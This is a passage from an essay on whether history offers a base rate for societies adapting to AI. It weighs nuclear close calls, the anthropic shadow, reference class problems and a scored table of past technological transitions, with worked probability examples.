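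Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Tertrais finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons were prudent, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

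Even the danger in 1962 is disputed. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, asks whether the threat was that serious. A Chatham House (2022) paper acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss.

Other things would also have had to go wrong for these false alarms to lead to a nuclear launch. In 1979 and 1980, officers would have had to believe the screens over the sensors, and the president would have had to order a launch before any missile landed. In 1983, the general staff and Andropov would have had to act on a warning that the radars contradicted. Tertrais therefore seems to be right about most false alarms.

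B-59 is harder to dismiss because three men on board could have fired the nuclear torpedo without asking anyone. If it had sunk an American ship, it would have started nuclear fighting in the middle of the worst crisis of the Cold War. Nuclear war would still not have been certain, since Kennedy could have chosen not to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The outcome of another incident that day depended on even fewer people. An American spy plane got lost and strayed over Soviet territory, and two fighters armed with nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to escort it home. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Lewis and colleagues quote, writes that the only remaining control on those missiles was the discipline of the individual pilots.

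### Safe organisations or normal accidents

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) uses incidents like these to compare two theories about dangerous technology. High-reliability theorists, who studied organisations such as air traffic control, argue that people can run hazardous systems very safely, provided leaders make safety a priority, install backups, train staff to notice problems and learn from mistakes.

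The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads too quickly for people to stop it. He called such accidents "normal". Backups may not help much, because they add more parts that can interact.

A calculation shows why the two theories disagree about backups. Suppose two warning systems each have a 1% chance of giving a false alarm during a crisis. If their faults are independent, both will give a false alarm in about 1 in 10,000 crises. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that affects both, such as an error in shared software, both will give a false alarm in about 11 in 10,000 crises, and the shared fault will cause about 10 of those 11.

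Sagan found that the American record fitted Perrow's theory better than its good outcome suggested. Safety measures had caused danger, as when the test messages produced the false alarm of 1980. The military's learning was also limited, since it moved its testing to a separate site after the 1979 alarm, but this did not prevent a chip from failing the following year.

High-reliability theorists can reply that both alarms ended within minutes because the satellites and radars were separate from the faulty computers. They can also object that Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen. Sagan's evidence shows that the safeguards were less reliable than officials believed, but not how likely they were to all fail at the same time.

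### Luck and learning

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, has written most about nuclear luck, by which he roughly means cases where something other than officials' control over the weapons prevented an explosion. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas 2017) argues that people are overconfident about how well they can manage nuclear crises and have failed to learn from 1962. *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (Pelopidas 2020) traces part of the problem to a "survivability bias" in scholarship. Scholars can only study a history without a nuclear war after 1945, and they can easily mistake that outcome for proof of control. Hindsight bias makes the mistake easier.

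It is unclear whether having a sensible officer on duty counts as luck. Armies choose and train their officers, and if nine out of ten would have done what Petrov did, the system deserves much of the credit. Petrov thought his colleagues would have acted differently. He had trained as an engineer, and he said they were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, though nobody can now test how they would have responded.

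d’Ambruoso, in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!*, makes the best case that restraint was more than luck. He argues that leaders look harder for a way out as a nuclear crisis gets worse, because they are afraid of dying. As the Cuban crisis grew, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tightened his control over the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders then learn from the fright. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline after 1962. In 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviet Union, and President Reagan responded by seeking talks. Pakistan's prime minister reached out to India after a clash in 2019. D'Ambruoso adds that fear of retaliation and moral revulsion both discourage nuclear use, so one may hold if the other fails.

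If he is right, luck and adaptation can go together. Kalanyos's study of the 1983 war scare, *What Luck Has to Do With It*, also finds that experiencing nuclear luck can make people more careful. A lucky escape in 1962 may have made the following decades safer.

But fear restrains only people who know what is happening. Khrushchev's tighter control did not reach a submarine that had lost contact with Moscow, and a leader who believes missiles are on their way may be frightened into launching. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that no single model fits every crisis, because crises differ in how controllable they are and in how much either side gains by using nuclear weapons first. D'Ambruoso also concedes that new leaders sometimes have to relearn the lessons. His claim that no nuclear crisis has spun out of control is true, but it would also be true if the world had just been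 lucky.

### What surviving twenty close calls would show

Suppose that there have been twenty close calls since 1945, each with the same independent chance of ending in nuclear war. The probability of surviving all of them is

0.99²⁰ = 82% if each had a 1% chance of war

0.90²⁰ = 12% if each had a 10% chance

Someone who first thought these two possibilities equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of 0.82/(0.82 + 0.12), or 87%. Survival is therefore evidence that the close calls were not very dangerous. But the world had a 12% chance of surviving even if they were dangerous, so it is quite possible that they were and the world was lucky.

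A nuclear close call is evidence of both danger and safety, and under Laplace's rule of succession the two can nearly cancel out. After twenty close calls without a war, the rule gives the next one a 1/22 chance of ending in war. If close calls happen once every four years, the risk is about 1.1% a year. If historians then find twenty more in the archives from the same period, the chance per close call falls to 1/42, but the rate doubles to one every two years, so the annual risk barely changes, rising to about 1.2%.

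The reasons the incidents ended safely matter more than their number. Scouras considers case studies of close calls an essential foundation for estimating the likelihood of nuclear war, but thinks they have to be combined with other methods because no single method is good enough alone.

The assumption that the close calls were independent and equally dangerous is also wrong. Four of the thirteen on the Chatham House list happened in October and November 1962. Suppose the Cuban crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, Kennedy's lower figure, and each of the other nine incidents had a 1% chance. The probability of avoiding war throughout would then be 0.67 × 0.99⁹, or about 61%, and nearly all of the danger would have come from a single crisis. Tertrais could then be right about most close calls while Pelopidas is right that luck mattered a great deal.

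One can also ignore the close calls and just count the years without a full-scale nuclear war. Hellman (2020) tries to estimate the annual risk of such a war only to the nearest power of ten, and argues that 10% is almost surely too high given the record so far.

| Risk of nuclear war per year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 92% |

The record practically rules out a constant risk of 10% a year but does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since eighty years without nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1%. But over the next eighty years, a 1% annual risk adds up to a 55% chance of nuclear war, while a 0.1% risk adds up to about 8%.

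### The anthropic shadow

These calculations treat survival as evidence. Some researchers think this is a mistake for disasters that could have killed everyone, because nobody would be around to observe them. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named the resulting gap in the historical record the "anthropic shadow".

Let *P* be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain people at the end of the period, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

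*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The numerator is the chance that a catastrophe happens and people survive it. The denominator is the chance that people still exist, either because no catastrophe happened (1 − *P*) or because they survived one (*PQ*).

With *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets. Catastrophe strikes 500 of them, leaving survivors on 50, and the other 500 are unharmed. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or about 9%, have a catastrophe in their records. If the inhabitants took that share as the risk, they would estimate 9% when the true figure is 50%.

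The error gets worse as catastrophes get deadlier. If nobody ever survives one (*Q* = 0), every surviving planet has a clean record. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have no confidence in using history to estimate the probability of events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risk. Thomas accepts the formula but thinks people draw the wrong lesson from it. The formula starts from a known risk and gives what survivors will probably see. People estimating the risk have to infer it from what they see. Their evidence includes their own survival, which the formula takes for granted and which would have been unlikely if the risk had been high.

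Suppose a planet's inhabitants have lived through 11 periods with one catastrophe, the 9% frequency from before. They know that *Q* is 0.1 and want to work out whether the true risk per period is 50% or 9%.

| Evidence | Probability if the risk is 50% | Probability if the risk is 9% | Which risk it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 9%, by about 280 to 1 |
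| There was one catastrophe, given that people survived | 39% | 10% | 50%, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 9%, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with one catastrophe points to a higher risk than 9%. But survival is much stronger evidence for a low risk, and the two together support the frequency the inhabitants observed.

Thomas shows that this result does not depend on the numbers chosen. If there were *k* catastrophes, the chance that people survived them all is *Q*ᵏ, whatever *P* was. So once people know how many catastrophes there were, they learn nothing more about *P* from the fact that none was fatal. They can estimate *P* much as they would estimate a coin's bias by counting heads.

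Thomas argues that survivors can treat their own survival as evidence, even though they could not have observed any other outcome. He imagines a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth's history from a safe distance. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason why he should reach a different conclusion just because he is Jack.

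He also compares two ways to study the Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns little from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, because some people on the diet would reach 100 even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

The reply is weakest on whether humanity is more like the first group or the second. If the universe contains a great many inhabited planets, some will survive at almost any level of risk, and anyone asking the question must live on one of them. Someone who reasons this way can discount the first row of the table, and the second row then favours the higher risk. Thomas acknowledges that his argument depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

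Still, his answer seems better for a question about the Earth. Jill watched one particular planet, and its survival was not why she chose it. It would be strange if she could learn something about the danger there that Jack could not learn from the same records.

The reply does not help optimists who cite a list of surviving states, because compiling such a list is like seeking out centenarians. It also does not make an estimate from a short record precise. Thomas's result holds for a long record with a constant risk, but nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and the arsenals, the leaders and the number of nuclear states have changed in that time.

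### Would a nuclear war have left anyone to record it?

Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow probably has little effect on the evidence from this part of history. A nuclear war in 1962 would have killed huge numbers of people in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union, but most people in South America, Africa and Australia would probably have survived the explosions. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but people would still survive to record it.

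If a nuclear war had a 90% chance of leaving people who could study it, the formula with *P* = 0.5 gives 0.45/0.95, or 47%, barely below the true 50%. A war with the much larger arsenals of the 1980s might have left fewer survivors, so the effect could be somewhat stronger for that decade. The effect should be even weaker for the record on political power than for nuclear war, because people who lose power usually survive and can report it.

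## What a fair reference class would include

Japan's industrialisation, the ruin of the hand-loom weavers and the Cuban missile crisis are all precedents for how people might cope with AI, but they suggest different outcomes. Anyone who wants a base rate has to decide which cases to count.

### One case, many classes

Suppose that 70% of sixty-year-old women live to eighty, but the figure is 50% for those who smoke and 90% for those who run marathons. A woman of sixty who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups, so a doctor could quote her any of the three figures. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. The doctor could look only at women who both smoke and run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable figure. If the doctor keeps adding details, the class eventually contains only the patient.

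Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, although many philosophers have treated it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to a condition. The woman's chance is 70% given her age and 50% given that she also smokes, and the two figures do not conflict. But someone selling her a pension still has to choose a condition, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains. Likewise, "the chance that a society adapts" means little unless we specify which societies and which technologies, and even then people can disagree about whether that chance applies to AI.

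*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for a single case. A bank that forecasts thousands of loans can check its figures for each group of borrowers and correct those that turn out wrong, but nobody can do that with civilisations.

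### Forecasting the cost of a bridge

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes a practical way for planners to choose and use a class, called reference class forecasting. They find a group of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and decide where the new project belongs in that distribution. They deliberately ignore most details of the plan, because people who concentrate on the details tend to be too hopeful. On average, bridges and tunnels have cost 33.8% more than forecast and railways 44.7% more, so a bridge estimated at £100 million will probably cost nearer £134 million. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

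Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. Team members guessed it would take 18 to 30 months. Then one of them, a curriculum expert, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

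The expert gave a good forecast partly because he remembered the teams that gave up. If he had looked only at finished curricula in a library, he would have learned that such projects take seven to ten years without learning that many of them fail.

This method suits bridges much better than civilisations. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), about a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 similar projects as the usual minimum. Governments have records of many more bridges than that, while most lists of great technological transitions are shorter. Planners also agree on how to measure an overrun, and one bridge's overrun seldom causes another's. Flyvbjerg warns that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent and that choosing a class is harder for an unfamiliar technology, and both problems could apply to AI.

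### Lists of general-purpose technologies

Economists have compiled lists of major technologies that might seem to provide a ready-made reference class. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995), Bresnahan and Trajtenberg identify general-purpose technologies by three features: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they make research in those sectors more productive. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer. In *Economic Transformations* (2005), Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list about two dozen technologies from the last 10,000 years.

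Lists of general-purpose technologies differ because the category has no sharp boundary. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey propose six criteria, including a wide range of applications and the absence of close substitutes, but accept that some cases will remain doubtful. Other economists recognise only two or three such technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why the book counts ships but not screws, which are part of almost every machine.

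Even a perfect list of technologies would not give a base rate of adaptation, because it would leave out what happened to the societies that faced them. Bekar and colleagues include the three-masted sailing ship, which made global trade possible and encouraged the growth of marine insurance and joint-stock companies. They also say it enabled Europeans to colonise the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia. The ship is a single entry on their list and looks like a success. A list of every society that Europeans reached in such ships would have many entries, and a lot of them would be disasters.

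The lists also include technologies that hardly put societies at risk. According to Bekar and colleagues, lasers meet all six criteria but caused little upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. Surviving lasers is therefore weak evidence that societies can adapt to dangerous technologies, just as Canada's lack of a revolution in 1890 is weak evidence about what prevents revolutions. Nuclear weapons, however, do not qualify because most of the economy has no use for them.

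Economists drew up these lists to study growth, and for that purpose none of this is a fault. Mokyr remarks that Lipsey and colleagues have few qualms about being "Whiggish" or "Eurocentric" in explaining how the West grew rich. Such a study can skip most of the failures, as can Mayr's history of biology.

### Adoption country by country

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn have data much closer to what a base rate requires. Their paper *The CHAT Dataset* (2009) covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over two centuries, from steamships to cash machines. Their study of 15 technologies, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that newer technologies spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* extends the analysis to 31 technologies and puts the average at 41 years.

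A technology's arrival in a country does not mean many people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they use them. A historian who records only the date of arrival will make the world look more uniformly adapted than it is.

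These data also have gaps. Fifteen technologies in 166 countries make 2,490 technology-country pairs. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) had enough data for 1,278 of them and obtained precise, plausible estimates for two thirds of those, about a third of all pairs. The missing pairs are unlikely to be a random sample, since collapsing governments seldom publish statistics.

Comin and Hobijn's dataset also treats a country that splits or merges as continuing if most of the territory stays together, so the Soviet Union and Russia are one country. This is sensible for tracking technology use over time, but a small state absorbed by a larger one can easily disappear from the record. The data measure how much technology people used, regardless of who controlled it, so a kilometre of railway counts the same whether an independent government built it or a colonial one built it to move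 troops.

### Rules for a fairer sample

A historian who wanted a base rate of adaptation could follow six rules:

1. Treat one society facing one technology as one case.
2. Admit cases because the society was exposed to the technology, whatever happened afterwards.
3. Include societies that lost their independence or disappeared.
4. Choose the end date before looking at the outcomes.
5. Score the survival of the state, ordinary people's welfare and their political power separately.
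6. Allow for cases that influenced one another.

The second rule needs a definition of exposure that does not depend on success. For a society that adopted a technology itself, exposure can begin with the first commercial or military use. For other societies, it can begin when a power that had the technology attacked them, imposed a treaty or began flooding their markets. These dates will be rough. Bekar and colleagues say that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but that when it became one is debatable.

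The third rule requires a list of societies that does not depend on which ones survived. Our World in Data's *Colonial Dates Dataset (COLDAT)* would be a poor choice, because it covers only overseas colonies that are now independent countries. It would leave out the Lakota, who are not independent today, and the kingdoms that Ethiopia conquered, which are not independent either and were never overseas colonies. *Mapping the International System, 1886-2019*, by Schvitz, Girardin and colleagues, includes colonies and other dependencies as well as independent states. Its maps begin in 1886, so a historian would need Butcher and Griffiths's list of states for the decades before that.

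The sixth rule addresses what social scientists call Galton's problem. When the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples in 1888, Francis Galton asked how many were independent cases, since some might have copied their customs from others or inherited them from a common ancestor. Technological transitions have the same problem. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the countries that lead in adopting one technology tend to lead in adopting others. One country's success with steam, electricity and telephones is therefore weaker evidence than three unrelated countries each succeeding with one of them.

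### The rules applied

The table applies the rules to cases from earlier sections as they stood sixty years after exposure, or roughly a lifetime. As in the earlier table of seven countries, "partly" means independent but under heavy foreign control, and a question mark means the evidence is unclear. "Little to lose" means ordinary people had hardly any political power to begin with.

| Society and technology | Exposed | Judged | State survived | Welfare recovered | Political power |
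|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, printing | 1469 | 1529 | yes | ? | little to lose |
| Britain, factory machinery | 1780 | 1840 | yes | yes, but not hand-loom weavers | little to lose |
| United States, cotton gin | 1793 | 1853 | yes | yes, but not enslaved people | kept |
| United States, electricity | 1882 | 1942 | yes | yes, but not all telephone operators | kept |
| United States, nuclear weapons | 1945 | 2005 | yes | yes | kept |
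| Japan, industrial technology | 1853 | 1913 | yes | yes | little to lose |
| China, industrial technology | 1839 | 1899 | partly | no | little to lose |
| Egypt, industrial technology | 1840 | 1900 | no | ? | little to lose |
| Ottoman Empire, industrial technology | 1838 | 1898 | partly | ? | little to lose |
| Siam, industrial technology | 1855 | 1915 | yes | ? | little to lose |
| Ethiopia, industrial weapons | 1868 | 1928 | yes | ? | little to lose |
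| Korea, industrial technology | 1876 | 1936 | no | ? | little to lose |
| British-ruled India, factory cloth | 1810 | 1870 | lost earlier | ?, but not spinners and weavers | little to lose |
| Aztec Empire, ships, steel and cannon | 1519 | 1579 | no | no | little to lose |
| Lakota, railways | 1869 | 1929 | no | no | lost |
| Mahdist Sudan, modern firearms and gunboats | 1885 | 1945 | no | ? | little to lose |
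| Gera, Gomma and Gumma (three kingdoms), imported rifles | 1880s | 1940s | no | ? | little to lose |

The familiar version of the argument uses printing, machinery, electricity and nuclear weapons, each in a society that coped. The share of states that survived changes a great deal as cases are added to this list under the rules. India does not count towards this share because it had already lost its independence, and states rated "partly" do not count as having survived.

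| Cases counted | Cases | States that survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four familiar cases | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Eight more cases, all in countries that still exist, with every case judged today | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| The same twelve, judged after sixty years | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Six societies that disappeared as well | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Closely linked cases merged | 14 | 6 | 43% |

The share falls from 100% to 43% with no new facts about any of the cases. The one failure in the second row is Venice, which fell to Napoleon more than three centuries after its first printing press, so a late end date can hide successes as well as failures. In the last row, the three American cases count as one, and so do the three kingdoms that fell to Menelik's armies. Merging them barely changes the share but leaves fewer cases. The remaining cases are still not all independent, because Japan's success contributed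 to Korea's failure.

None of these percentages is a good estimate of how often states survived. Historians discuss the Aztecs and the Mahdists largely because their states fell, so adding them by hand breaks the second rule and favours the pessimists. To get a fair sample, researchers would need to draw societies at random from a full list and only then look up what happened to them.

There is even less evidence on the other two outcomes, welfare and political power. Average welfare recovered in five of the 19 cases and did not in three. The other 11 are uncertain, so the share that recovered could be anywhere from 26% to 84%. Ordinary people had substantial political power to lose in only four cases, the three American ones and the Lakota, whose leaders depended heavily on consent. Merging the American cases leaves one success and one failure. Even the American success is incomplete, because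 Southern states took the vote from most of their Black citizens in the decades when electricity was spreading. Electricity did not cause this, and the technology may not have caused many of the successes either.

### How much a recount can matter

Suppose an optimist knows of ten past transitions, all successful. Laplace's rule of succession gives an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next one goes well. A search of the archives then turns up ten forgotten cases, four of them successful. With 14 successes out of 20, the rule gives 15/22, or 68%. The estimated chance of failure has risen from 8% to 32%, although most known cases are still successes.

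Galton's problem makes the new figure less certain than it looks. If ρ is the average correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, *n* cases contain roughly as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 cases and a modest correlation of 0.2, this comes to 20/4.8, or about four. The standard error of the 70% success rate, a measure of how far it could be off by chance, rises from about 10 percentage points to about 22. A historian could add many more cases from the same empire or the same war and learn very little.

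### Giving more weight to cases that resemble AI

Another way to improve the estimate is to give more weight to cases that are more like AI. AI could spread quickly, replace a great deal of human labour and affect every country at about the same time. Britain's factory machinery replaced labour, but over several decades. The conquest of the Aztec Empire took about two years, but the Spaniards wanted to use the Aztecs' labour, not replace it. Nuclear weapons threatened the whole world soon after their invention but put hardly anyone out of work. No case in the table has all three features, so requiring a close match would leave nothing to count. Flyvbjerg describes the same difficulty with bridges, where a reference class has to be broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for its cases to be comparable.

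Weights can also produce almost any answer. In five of the 18 cases used to measure state survival, a society took up the technology itself, and all five states survived. In the other 13, the technology arrived with a more powerful outsider, and only three survived. Someone who regards AI as a normal technology could reasonably count each of the five cases five times, which gives

(5 × 5 + 3)/(5 × 5 + 13) = 74%

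Someone who expects AI to behave more like a powerful rival could count each of the 13 five times instead:

(5 + 5 × 3)/(5 + 5 × 13) = 29%

Both sets of weights are defensible, and the whole difference comes from what each person believed about AI before looking at any history. Choosing weights after seeing these results would be like choosing cases by their outcome.

It would help if people on both sides agreed on the weights before anyone scored the cases, and if historians reported results for a range of weights. They could also test the weights. If speed matters as much as someone claims, weights based on speed should help predict outcomes in past cases that person did not use to choose the weights. But this method can't test a feature that no past technology had, such as the ability to do nearly all human work.

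### Why arguments about precedents stall

Even without a proper sample, people could argue better about precedents. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander examines an online argument that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He replies that people have also worried too little, for example about tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone using false alarms as a guide would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and that it may be impossible to show. He adds in a footnote that even the fears about coffee were not all foolish, since some coffee houses did breed revolution, as kings had feared.

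Alexander also argues that how much a single example should persuade anyone depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose that only 5% of feared technologies turned out to be safe. Someone who can search through a hundred of them would still find at least one safe example 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). An example chosen by an advocate is therefore almost worthless as evidence, whereas one drawn at random would be some evidence. Alexander applies this to his own side too. People who worry about AI like to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That story was also chosen because it fitted the argument.

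Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that badly chosen examples are only part of the disagreement, and that people who expect AI to transform society differ from people who doubt it mainly in how they see history. In their view, the debate depends on three questions that science cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, stay steady or stall. They cite Theodore Modis, a critic of exponential forecasts, who fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Use has since reached about 92% in the United States.

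Fisher and Severini are right that the choice of time frame affects which cases seem relevant. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extends his trend back to the beginning of the universe, while the economist Daron Acemoglu declines to forecast more than ten years ahead. But Fisher and Severini underestimate how much evidence can help. Adaptation depends less on whether AI is really intelligent than on whether it can do people's work, which employers can find out. METR's study of Anthropic also shows that researchers can measure whether progress is accelerating, at least within one company.

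In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to break down the arguments about AI in interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, opposing speakers disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. About three quarters of all the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Someone who cites past adaptation may similarly assume, without saying so, that the remembered cases are a fair sample.

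Yann LeCun says on a podcast that throughout history countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. A historian could test this on a fair sample by checking whether each society exposed to a breakthrough found a countermeasure in time. The sample would include both Ethiopia, which bought rifles before the battle of Adwa, and the Mahdists, who had no countermeasure to British machine guns at Omdurman. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies on the same podcast that an existential disaster allows no second chance. No sample of past societies can test that claim directly, because humanity has not yet had such a disaster.
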